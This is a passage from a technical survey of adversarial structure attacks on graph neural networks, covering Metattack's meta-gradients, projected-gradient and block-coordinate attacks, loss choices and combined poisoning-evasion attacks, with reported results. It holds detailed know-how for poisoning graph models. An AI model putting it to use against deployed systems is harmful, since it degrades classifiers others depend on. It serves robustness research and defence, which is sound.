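The *direct term*, ∂L/∂A, describes what an edge would do to the predictions of a model with fixed weights. The *training term* describes what the edge would do by changing the weights. To find dθ_T/dA, differentiate the update rule:

dθ_{t+1}/dA = dθ_t/dA − α · d/dA [ ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A) ].

The recursion starts from zero, because the initial weights are random and do not depend on the graph. The bracket depends on A both directly and through θ_t, so written out in full the rule is

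dθ_{t+1}/dA = ( I − α H_t ) · dθ_t/dA − α · ∂²L_train/∂A∂θ,

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The last term is the edge's influence on the current update, and the rest carries forward its influence on all earlier ones. In practice the attacker's software stores the training run and works backwards through it.

A model with one weight shows why the training term matters. The model predicts θ times a node's average feature, and the correct output is 1. A labelled node has the feature 1, and the attacker considers adding an edge of weight a from it to a node with the feature −1. The labelled node's average is then (1 − a)/(1 + a), which falls from 1 to 0 as a goes from 0 to 1. The test node also has an average feature of 1, which the edge is too far away to affect. The loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.5, and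 training takes two steps from θ = 0.

Without the edge, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, and the test loss is 0.03. The direct term is zero because the edge cannot reach the test node. The recursion gives dθ/da = −1 after the first step and −0.5 after the second, so the meta-gradient is (0.75 − 1) · (−0.5) = 0.125. Its positive sign correctly indicates that adding the edge would increase the test loss. With the whole edge in place, the labelled node's average feature is zero, so the weight stays at 0 and the test loss is 0.5. The meta-gradient detects damage that a calculation with fixed weights would miss, but underestimates it by a factor of almost four.

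### From a gradient to a changed edge

The gradient describes a slight increase in an entry of A. Adding an edge is an increase, but removing one is a decrease, so Metattack reverses the sign for pairs that are already linked:

S(u, v) = ( 1 − 2a_uv ) · [ ∇_A^meta L ]_uv.

The factor is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. (In their main text, Zügner and Günnemann define the score with the gradient of L_atk, which would select the changes that help the model most. Their pseudocode uses the gradient of L_self, as here.)

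Metattack flips the permitted pair with the highest score. It then resets the surrogate to random weights, trains it again on the changed graph and computes a new meta-gradient for the next flip. In the main experiments each of these training runs took 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum, so an attack with 399 changes required 399 runs. An ordinary gradient step would be quicker, but it would turn nearly every entry of A into a fraction. (Meta-PGD, a later attack, allows fractional edges during the search.)

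The surrogate is Nettack's linear model, Â²XW, with the softmax restored because the loss is computed from probabilities. Metattack estimates each edge's effect from gradients, which is less accurate than Nettack's exact scoring but includes the edge's effect on training. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) identifies the surrogate's instability as a further source of error and proposes averaging gradients over several steps and models.

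### Costs and cheaper versions

Metattack scores every pair of nodes, which requires a matrix with N² entries. According to Zügner and Günnemann's analysis, storing the weights from all T training steps adds T times the number of weights to the memory needed, and each flip takes on the order of T · N² time. They put the practical limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023), Liu, Luo and colleagues needed 533 seconds to change 5% of Cora-ML's edges with Meta-Self on a V100 graphics card, a little over a second per edge. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024), Yoon, In and colleagues measured 5.5 GB of memory use on a version of Cora with only 2,485 nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, the matrix of scores alone would occupy about 115 GB in single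 precision.

Zügner and Günnemann tested two kinds of shortcut. The *first-order* approximation, which Finn and colleagues had proposed for meta-learning in 2017, drops the training term and keeps only the direct term at the end of training. The other shortcut adapts an idea of Nichol and Schulman from 2018 and adds up direct gradients over the whole training run:

Σ_t [ λ ∇_A L_train(θ_t, A) + (1 − λ) ∇_A L_self(θ_t, A) ],

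treating the weights as constants at each step. Setting λ to 1 gives *A-Meta-Train*, and setting it to 0.5 gives *A-Meta-Both*. Neither needs second derivatives or a stored training run, so memory falls to the order of N², though the running time stays similar. There is no exact derivation behind this sum. The intuition is that it finds edges that would have raised the loss throughout training, including the early steps that decide where the weights end up.

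### What 5% of the edges did

The 2019 experiments used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, with labels for 10% of the nodes. Zügner and Günnemann ran every attack on five random splits and trained each victim model ten times on the resulting graphs. The victims were a GCN, the Column Network and DeepWalk, the same as for Nettack.

The main baseline was DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally". Waniek and colleagues devised it in 2018 to hide people and communities in a social network. DICE decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. It removes edges only between nodes of the same class and adds them only between nodes of different classes. Unlike the other attacks in the table, it uses the true class of every node, including the test nodes. The figures are error rates in per cent after each attack changed 5% of the edges.

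| Graph and model | Clean | DICE | First-order | A-Meta-Train | A-Meta-Both | Meta-Train | Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 17.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 34.6 |
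| Citeseer, Column Network | 28.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 7.6 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 59.0 |

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self's 399 changes made the GCN misclassify about 200 more of the 2,529 unlabelled papers, or one for every two changes. DICE, which knows every node's class, added only about 35 errors. Most of the edges that Metattack adds join different classes, as DICE's do, so mixing the classes cannot fully explain Metattack's larger effect. The first-order attack barely changed any of the citation results, which suggests that looking only at the end of training is a poor way to find harmful edges.

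Later reruns agree closely with these numbers. On Cora-ML, Liu and colleagues found that Meta-Self lowered GCN accuracy from 84.0% to 76.2%, and Yoon and colleagues found a drop from 85.3% to 76.4%.

Self-training worked better against GCNs at this budget, and more accurate label predictions would not clearly have improved it. When Zügner and Günnemann gave the attack the true test labels instead of the predicted ones, the GCN's error fell to 21.0% on Cora-ML but rose to 25.6% on PolBlogs. Self-training's advantage over Meta-Train also depends on the budget. With 10% of the edges changed, Meta-Train did more damage to the GCN on Cora-ML (37.3% error against 34.5%) and on PolBlogs, but much less on Citeseer.

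Small budgets had little effect on the citation graphs. In Cora-ML, changing 1% of the edges, or about 80, raised the GCN's error only from 16.6% to 17.0%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. The increase in error then grew faster than the budget, with the error reaching 24.5% at 5% and 34.5% at 10%. PolBlogs was more vulnerable, and changing 1% of its edges raised the GCN's error from 6.4% to 11.4%.

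Metattack transferred inconsistently to DeepWalk. On PolBlogs, Meta-Self left DeepWalk with an error rate of 59%, worse than random guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer, the same attack had no effect on DeepWalk, while DICE raised its error by four points. Zügner and Günnemann also turned Nettack into a global attack by picking a random target for each change. On Citeseer, this did better than DICE, raising DeepWalk's error to 41.2% and the GCN's to 31.9%, but on the other two graphs it had not finished after three days. DeepWalk never trains on the labels that Metattack uses to mislead the surrogate, so its occasional success against DeepWalk is perhaps more surprising than its failures.

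The length of the surrogate's training also affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. With ten steps instead of 100, Meta-Self did more harm to the GCN on Cora-ML (29.7%) but less on Citeseer (29.9%) and PolBlogs (17.4%). On PubMed, whose 19,717 nodes are near the method's limit, Zügner and Günnemann reported only an averaged version with 30 steps. It raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, about one point more than DICE.

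Hiding most of the graph from the attacker weakened the attack considerably. Zügner and Günnemann kept the labelled nodes, added random neighbours until they had 30% of the graph, and ran the attack on that part with a 10% budget. The GCN's error reached 21.2% on Cora-ML, against 34.5% with full knowledge. On Citeseer it was 28.7%, practically the same as on the clean graph, although the averaged version of the attack, which needs less computation, reached 30.9%.

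### Worse than ignoring the links

Zügner and Günnemann also trained a logistic regression on Citeseer that used only the papers' words and ignored the citations. The GCN and the Column Network were more accurate than this classifier on the clean graph, but less accurate after Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, about 188 of 3,757.

Citeseer is a favourable case for this demonstration because the links gave the clean GCN a lead of less than four points over the word classifier. The clean GCN classified 71.5% of the papers correctly, and the word classifier scored above the poisoned Column Network's 67.8%. On a graph where the links contribute more, an attacker would have to do more damage before using the links became worse than ignoring them.

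### Where the damage sits

A poisoned graph could harm a GCN by giving it misleading neighbours when it makes predictions, or by causing it to learn bad weights during training. Zügner and Günnemann separated these effects by training one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, then testing each set of weights on both graphs.

A GCN trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one, where a quarter of the edges had changed. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph had an accuracy of 0.52 on the clean graph and below 0.50 on the poisoned one, so restoring every edge after training recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

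In this respect Metattack works quite differently from Nettack, whose direct attacks misled GCNs with their original weights as well as retrained ones. An attacker who used Metattack's edges against an already trained model would have gained two percentage points. After an attack, the system's owner therefore needs to retrain the model as well as clean the graph. However, the experiment covers one graph and a very large budget, so the division between the two effects may differ elsewhere.

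Yoon and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in the edges. On Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled, an average of 177.5 out of 182.5 changes were to pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled node. Only 0.5 were to pairs of unlabelled nodes, although these make up about four fifths of all possible pairs. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, so an edge has to be near one of them to influence the weights.

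To check this explanation, they measured the two terms of the meta-gradient separately. The direct term was about the same size for all kinds of pairs, while the training term was much larger around labelled nodes. They also ran the attack with fixed weights, which removes the training term. The changes then spread to unlabelled pairs, and the attack became far weaker. These results count against the analysis in *DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021), which treated the training term as a constant and concluded that Metattack and Nettack follow similar patterns.

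### Attempts to spend the budget better

Yoon and colleagues regarded the concentration on labelled nodes as a flaw because it leaves most of the graph unexplored. Their attack, Metacon, adds a training loss to the surrogate that covers unlabelled nodes. This loss is lower when the surrogate makes similar predictions for the same node in the graph and in a copy with some edges missing. More of the changes then fell between unlabelled nodes, and the GCN's post-attack accuracy dropped from 65.9% to 63.9% on Citeseer and from 76.4% to 75.7% on Cora-ML. These gains are modest for an attack that can search much more of the graph, so changing edges around labelled nodes was probably already a good use of the budget.

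Liu and colleagues objected to the attacker's loss instead. Metattack uses cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the node's presumed class. The slope of this loss has size 1/p, so a node with p = 0.1 counts four times as much as one with p = 0.4, although the model has probably already misclassified the first node. As the attack lowers a node's p, the node's weight grows, and the attack keeps using changes on it even after succeeding. Their variant, GraD, minimizes p directly, which removes the 1/p weight.

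Liu and colleagues reported that, with 5% of the edges changed, GraD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 55.8% on Citeseer, compared with 60.4% for Meta-Self, and to 75.0% on Cora-ML, compared with 76.2%. Yoon and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage. In their comparison, GraD left accuracy at 66.4% on Citeseer, slightly above the result for Metattack, and at 76.1% on Cora-ML, only 0.3 points below it. The two groups prepared the graphs differently. Liu and colleagues' main tests included nodes outside the largest connected component, but they also reported a clear advantage without those nodes, so the difference in preparation doesn't settle the disagreement. The argument about wasted changes is sound, but its practical value on these graphs is uncertain.

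Yoon and colleagues also tried to get around the memory limit by splitting larger graphs into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes and attacking each piece separately. On Reddit, a graph of 231,443 posts, this version of Metattack changed 0.05% of the edges and reduced accuracy from 95.17% to 95.04%.

### Beyond node classification

Recent papers still cite Metattack as a representative poisoning attack. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) uses it as the example of a global attack, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists it as the meta-learning approach to poisoning. Researchers have also applied it to other tasks. For example, *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses Metattack and Nettack to test GNNs that divide a network into densely linked groups.

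The derivation requires only a model that trains by gradient descent and a loss that the attacker wants to raise, so the outputs need not be classes. In *link prediction*, for instance, the model estimates whether two nodes should be connected, as when a social network suggests a contact. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, attacked the variational graph autoencoder (VGAE), which Kipf and Welling introduced in 2016. The VGAE encodes each node as a probability distribution over vectors and predicts links from those vectors.

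Their attacker trains its own VGAE on the original graph. After each pass through the data, it computes an attack loss for the chosen pair of nodes, which is high when the model is wrong about that pair. It adds up these losses over the training run, takes the gradient of the sum with respect to the adjacency matrix, and ranks all node pairs by the size of their gradient entries. It then works down the list, adding a missing link where the gradient is positive and removing an existing one where it is negative, until the budget is used up. Unlike Metattack, it does not retrain the model or recompute the gradient between changes. This takes much less computation, but the ranking does not account for earlier changes.

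Li and colleagues ran 20 attempts per setting on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. With a budget of 1% of the links, the attack made the VGAE predict a false link in every attempt on Cora and Citeseer and in 90% of attempts on PubMed. Metattack, as they adapted it for comparison, succeeded in 60–65% of attempts, and random rewiring in 15%. Making the model overlook a real link was harder. Their attack managed that in 40–45% of attempts, against 35–40% for Metattack. (One sentence in their discussion has the two tasks the wrong way round, but the tables and the conclusion agree.)

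With 20 attempts, each success adds five percentage points, so the advantage on real links amounts to one or two cases at most. The lead on false links is too large to be chance, but the conditions favoured the attack. A budget of one per cent of Cora's links allows about 50 changes to alter a single prediction, and the published algorithm does not forbid inserting the target link itself into the training graph. Li and colleagues also tested the attack on whole sets of links with one shared budget, which is closer to Metattack's original aim, and it was only slightly better than the existing methods.

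## Attacks by relaxed gradients, and attacks on very large graphs

Nettack and Metattack build an attack one change at a time, so an early choice can turn out to be poor after later changes. In 2019, researchers began to search for all the changes together. During the search, each possible edge flip has a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker converts these values into an ordinary graph only at the end. The first version of this method needed memory that grew with the square of the number of nodes. A 2021 version removed that limit, which made it possible to attack graphs with millions of nodes.

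### A probability for every flip

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the projected gradient descent (PGD) topology attack. It gives every pair of nodes a variable s_uv, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise. The changed graph is

A′_uv = A_uv + (1 − 2A_uv) · s_uv.

The attack then *relaxes* the problem by letting each s_uv take any value from 0 to 1. With s_uv = 0.3, a missing edge gets weight 0.3 and an existing edge keeps weight 0.7. A GCN can make predictions on a weighted graph, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss and adjust all the variables at once.

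Each round has two steps. The first is an ordinary gradient step with step size η,

a = s − η ∇L_atk(s),

and it may push some values below 0 or above 1, or push their sum over the budget. The second step, the *projection*, moves a to the nearest point that respects the limits. Write clip for the operation that replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. If the clipped values sum to Δ or less, then s = clip(a). Otherwise

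s = clip(a − μ), with μ chosen so that the values sum to exactly Δ.

Suppose the budget is one flip and the gradient step gives four pairs the values 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. Clipping alone would leave a sum of 2.1. Subtracting μ = 0.45 before clipping gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. No formula gives μ directly, but the sum falls as μ rises, so the attacker can find μ by bisection.

If s_uv is the probability of flipping the pair (u, v), the values sum to the expected number of flips, and the projection keeps that sum within the budget. The third pair's value in the example has dropped to zero, but a later gradient step can raise it again.

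### From fractions back to a graph

After 200 rounds, Xu and colleagues drew 20 random graphs, flipping each pair with its final probability. They discarded the graphs that exceeded the budget and kept the most harmful of the rest.

A sampled graph can do less damage than the fractional graph it is drawn from, and GCN normalisation is one reason. For example, suppose a target has two links, the attacker has a budget of one flip, and four unrelated nodes have a single link each. Adding a whole edge to one of these nodes gives it a weight of 1/√(4 · 3) = 0.29 in the target's next representation. Adding an edge of weight 0.25 to all four gives them a combined weight of 4 · 0.25/√(4 · 2.25) = 0.33, because a low-weight edge only slightly raises the degree of the node at its other end. The relaxed search therefore spreads the budget over fractional edges, which a sampled graph cannot contain.

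Sampling from that solution is also wasteful. With four probabilities of 0.25, 42% of draws contain exactly one flip, 32% contain none, and 26% exceed the budget. With a large budget and many fractional values, roughly half of all draws exceed it. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds one more candidate to the draws, the graph that flips the Δ pairs with the highest probabilities. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) names this relaxation gap and limited scalability as the attack's two main weaknesses.

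### What the relaxation gained in 2019

Xu and colleagues attacked GCNs trained with 140 labelled papers on Cora and 120 on Citeseer, changing at most 5% of the edges. They tried two losses, cross-entropy and one adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. With the second, the attacker gains nothing more from a node once it is misclassified. The greedy baseline was Metattack without the retraining. The figures are error rates in per cent.

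| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 | – | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | – | – |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 27.8 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
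| Min-max, Carlini–Wagner | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

Against a fixed model on Cora, PGD added 9.8 points of error, the greedy attack added 7.0, and Metattack added 4.5. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack added two points on Cora-ML with five times the budget, so the share of its damage that depends on retraining evidently varies with the setting.

The min-max attack was meant for poisoning. It alternates between updating the model's weights to reduce the damage and updating s to increase it. Its results on retrained models look competitive with Metattack's, but the retrained weights came from the attack's own alternating procedure. Xu and colleagues warned that these weights might be poorly trained, which alone would raise the error. Mujkanovic and colleagues later described the alternating method as weaker than training on a graph from an evasion attack.

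### The cost of listing every pair

Like Metattack, PGD needs memory for every pair of nodes, because it stores a variable and a gradient for each. Ordinary GNN software saves memory by storing only the edges that exist, but an attacker who wants to add edges also needs gradients for the missing ones, which make up nearly all the pairs.

The existing edges of ogbn-arxiv fit in 23 MB, while the full adjacency matrix takes about 115 GB. The attack needs several times more memory than the matrix, because it also stores gradients and intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues put this at about 20 GB for PubMed, whose matrix takes 1.6 GB, and extrapolated to about 1 TB for ogbn-arxiv. The matrix for their largest graph, which has 111 million nodes, would take 49 petabytes.

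### PR-BCD: searching a small random block

The attacker can change at most Δ pairs of nodes, far fewer than the search space contains, so an attack doesn't need to keep every pair in memory. *Projected randomised block coordinate descent* (PR-BCD), the main attack from Geisler and colleagues, works on a small set of pairs, the *block*, and replaces the unpromising ones as it runs. All other pairs have the value zero and take up no memory.

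1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random. For an undirected graph, count each pair once and leave out self-loops.
2. Set s to zero for every pair in the block. (The software uses a tiny positive number, because some operations on sparse matrices delete entries that are exactly zero.)
3. Compute the GNN's predictions on the graph with the current fractional changes, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the b values.
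4. Take a gradient step, then apply the same projection as in PGD, so that the values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most Δ.
5. Keep the pairs whose value is above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the values are above zero, keep only the higher half of the block.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs and continue with steps 3 and 4 alone, with a shrinking step size.
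7. Return to the round with the highest loss and sample an ordinary graph from its values.

The projection in step 4 makes the selection in step 5 possible. It subtracts the same μ from every value, so the values of pairs with weak gradients fall to zero and those pairs leave the block. A pair that keeps raising the loss can remain for hundreds of rounds. If the block contained every pair and step 5 never ran, the algorithm would be PGD.

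The attack's memory use grows with b instead of N², although the GNN needs additional memory. The block must be larger than the budget, or the attacker could not use the whole budget. Geisler and colleagues used blocks of a million pairs for Cora-ML, about a quarter of all its pairs, and ten million for ogbn-arxiv, or 0.07%. Even if the search on ogbn-arxiv replaced the whole block in each of the 400 rounds that allow replacement, it would examine at most 28% of the pairs.

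This matters little, presumably because many different edges do similar harm. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched PGD over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, a small block weakened the attack, but extra rounds partly made up for it. Changing 10% of Cora-ML's edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% with PR-BCD and to 66.2% with PGD. On ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD used 4.3 GB. Geisler and colleagues state that training and attacking a model on that graph took less than two minutes, but the 1.55 seconds per round in their appendix would make it about 13 minutes.

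The greedy variant, GR-BCD, divides the budget evenly over the rounds. In each round it flips the pairs in the block with the largest gradients, then draws new pairs. It needs no step size, and the block can be smaller than the budget. But it rarely reverses a flip, which makes it less reliable on some models. On Cora-ML, it reduced a plain GCN's accuracy to 61.9%, slightly lower than the 63.5% after PR-BCD. It was clearly weaker than PR-BCD on a GCN that first spreads each edge over a wider neighbourhood, where accuracy was 70.3% after GR-BCD and 64.5% after PR-BCD.

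### SGA: searching only near the target

A local attack can save memory in another way, because a GNN with k layers uses only nodes within k links of the target. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact in its *simplified gradient-based attack* (SGA). SGA's surrogate is the same linear model as Nettack's, usually with k = 2.

SGA finds the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target. It extracts the part of the graph within k links of the target and adds a few nodes of that second class as possible new neighbours. An attacker can add at most Δ edges, so SGA keeps only the Δ candidates with the largest gradients. It then flips the best pair, recomputes the gradients and repeats. Whenever it adds an edge, it also adds any nodes that are now within k links. In a direct attack with average degree d, this leaves roughly d^k + Δ pairs to score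 at each step, while Nettack scores every node as a possible partner. On PubMed, Li and colleagues measured speed-ups over Nettack of up to 1,976 times for direct attacks and 5,753 times for influencer attacks. Their largest test graph was Reddit, with 232,965 nodes.

They also divided the surrogate's scores by a constant before the softmax, because very confident predictions made the gradients vanish. But the softmax cancels from the loss, as it does in Nettack, so in exact arithmetic the constant would shrink every gradient equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Its benefit must therefore come from avoiding rounding errors.

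The subgraph is small only if the target's neighbourhood is small. In many large networks a few nodes have a very large number of links, so the nodes within two or three steps of the target can make up much of the graph. Geisler and colleagues found that, on a product network with 2.4 million nodes, SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory with three layers and typically more than 32 GB with four.

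They also compared SGA with a local version of PR-BCD. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PR-BCD changed a GCN's prediction 92% of the time and SGA 58%. When the victim was the linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate, the rates were 91% and 83%. SGA's disadvantage therefore seems to come mostly from attacking a surrogate instead of the GCN itself, and only a little from its restricted search. On Cora-ML, with the same relative budget, the two attacks had similar success rates against a GCN (38% and 36%).

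### Which nodes to spend the budget on

Global attacks had another weakness, which was worse on larger graphs. Geisler and colleagues found that the cross-entropy could rise throughout an attack while accuracy barely changed, and in some runs accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its clean level. The attack was using its budget on nodes that the model had already misclassified.

Let m be a node's margin in raw scores, before the softmax, and p the probability of its true class. The attacker tries to raise one of these losses:

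- cross-entropy: −log p, averaged over all nodes;
- Carlini–Wagner: min(−m, 0);
- masked cross-entropy: −log p, averaged only over nodes that the model currently classifies correctly;
- tanh margin: −tanh(m).

With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In an example with three nodes, one edge change can lower the margin of any one node by 1. The table gives the resulting increase in each loss, before averaging.

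| Node | Margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | −2 → −3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Barely correct | 0.2 → −0.8 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Confidently correct | 4 → 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Only the change to the middle node creates a new error. Cross-entropy favours the first node, where a change cannot add an error. The Carlini–Wagner loss favours the third, which would need several more changes before its prediction flipped. The other two losses favour the middle node.

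Geisler and colleagues proved that this order is best under two simplifying assumptions: that attacks on different nodes do not affect each other, and that a node with a larger margin takes more changes to misclassify. An attacker with a fixed budget then causes the most errors by starting with the nodes that need the fewest changes, since replacing any of them with a node that needs more could never help. The first assumption is most plausible on a large graph with a small budget, where the attacked nodes tend to lie far apart.

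The best loss also depends on the search method. A greedy attack that changed 10% of Cora-ML's edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy and to 64.1% with masked cross-entropy. But under PGD, the masked version was less effective than plain cross-entropy, leaving accuracy at 73.6% rather than 72.0%.

The projection explains this reversal. Once the model misclassifies a node, the masked loss has zero gradient for that node and stops increasing the fractional edges that caused the error, but the projection still subtracts μ from them in every round. Their values shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again and the gradient returns, so the node moves back and forth across the decision boundary. The tanh margin keeps a small gradient past the boundary, so the attack moves nodes safely beyond it and then changes them little. PGD with the tanh margin left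 an accuracy of 66.2%.

The tanh margin's advantage has exceptions. Geisler and colleagues used PGD to perturb graphs against a GCN, then tested those graphs on a model using Soft Median, their robust averaging rule. The graphs made with cross-entropy did slightly more damage than those made with the tanh margin.

GraD, the variant of Metattack that minimises p directly, uses nearly the same idea. With two classes, p equals (1 + tanh(m/2))/2, so minimising p is equivalent to minimising the tanh margin with m halved.

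### Millions of nodes

Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD with the tanh margin to attack a GCN on a network of 2.4 million products, more than a hundred times as many nodes as PubMed. Training the model alone took about 30 GB of memory. To fit the attack on a 32 GB graphics card, they discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when they were needed to compute the gradient.

Changing about 2% of the edges, or more than a million, lowered accuracy from 75% to below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the links. Changing 5% of the edges lowered it to 49.5%, while DICE with the same budget left it at 71.7%.

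On ogbn-arxiv, a 10% budget reduced the GCN's accuracy from 70.6% to 23.5%, a much larger drop than on Cora-ML. Geisler and colleagues suggested that GNNs become more fragile as graphs grow. However, the two drops are not directly comparable, because the test set of ogbn-arxiv covers only 29% of its nodes while the budget depends on the total number of edges, so the attacker can make more changes per attacked node. The product network is 14 times larger than ogbn-arxiv, yet its GCN lost less accuracy with the same relative budget.

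For their largest graph, a citation network of 111 million papers, they switched to local attacks on PPRGo, a GNN built for graphs of that size. PPRGo scores each node from its own features, then takes a single weighted sum of the scores of the nodes most relevant to the target, instead of passing messages layer by layer. The weights are personalised PageRank values, which measure how often a random walk visits each node if it keeps restarting at the target.

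Changing the links into the target alters these scores, and recomputing them from scratch would require inverting a matrix with 111 million rows. The attack instead uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the new inverse from the old one when only one row of the matrix changes. The formula is differentiable, so PR-BCD can attack PPRGo without a surrogate. The attack used less than 3 GB of memory.

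With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, the attack changed 92.5% of the predictions on the large graph, compared with 32% on Cora-ML for the same model and relative budget. The large-graph figure comes from one run on 40 targets, so each target accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but the gap is still far too wide to be due to chance.

These are white-box evasion attacks, and Geisler and colleagues intended them mainly as a tool for defenders. The model's accuracy after such an attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find a more harmful change to the graph.

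### Poisoning with fractional edges

Relaxation also works for poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined it with Metattack's gradients in an attack they named Meta-PGD. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the current fractional graph, computes the meta-gradient, and updates and projects all the values as in PGD, instead of flipping a single edge as in Metattack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack, and recommended trying both. They also found that attacks through the training process almost always did more damage than training a model on a graph from an evasion attack. The fractional search needs more care than the greedy one because it sometimes stalled at the start. Starting from a graph that another attack had already changed could fix this.

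### Poisoning and evasion together

An attacker who can edit a public graph before training can often edit it again afterwards. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, studied an attacker who does both with one budget. The attacker looks for the poisoned graph Ĝ that minimises

L_atk( f_θ*(G*) ), where θ* minimises L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) )

and G* is the most harmful graph that the attacker can still reach from Ĝ after training. The poisoning therefore does not have to cause errors by itself. It can also push nodes close to the decision boundary, where the second stage can misclassify them cheaply.

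Erdogan and colleagues tried two ways of approximating this. The *sequential* attack uses half the budget for poisoning and the other half for an ordinary evasion attack. The *joint* attack runs a short evasion attack inside every round of the poisoning search, so that the choice of poisoning takes the later evasion attack into account. Both use PR-BCD, with meta-gradients for the poisoning stage. The table gives accuracy after attacks on 5% of the edges, averaged over ten runs. The combined column shows the result of whichever of the two attacks did better. GAT (graph attention network) is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

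| Model and graph | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GCN, Cora, inductive | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GCN, PubMed | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| GAT, Cora | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GAT, PubMed | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The combined attack beat pure poisoning in every test, but pure evasion did more damage to the GAT on Cora. An ideal combined attacker could never do worse than pure evasion, because it could keep the whole budget for the evasion stage. The shortfall must therefore come from the fixed half-and-half split of the budget or from an imperfect search.

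The advantage of combining poisoning with evasion is clearest in the inductive case, where the test nodes join the graph only after training. The GCN lost just seven points under poisoning alone, yet splitting the budget equally between poisoning and evasion did more harm than using all of it for evasion.

An accuracy of 3% on PubMed is far below the one third expected from random guessing among its three classes, but the conditions were extreme. The model had only 60 labelled nodes, and 5% of PubMed's edges is about 2,200 changes, or 37 per labelled node, compared with about two per labelled node for the same percentage on Cora.

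The test sets were also small, with a tenth of each graph's nodes. This helps explain why evasion alone reduced the GCN's accuracy to 41% on Cora, while PR-BCD left it at 70% on Cora-ML in the 2021 experiments, where the same 5% budget had to cover most of the graph. When Erdogan and colleagues enlarged the test set, evasion became much less effective. Poisoning weakened less, particularly on PubMed, because corrupting the signal from a few labelled nodes affects predictions across the whole graph.

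## Attackers who know little or cannot edit existing edges

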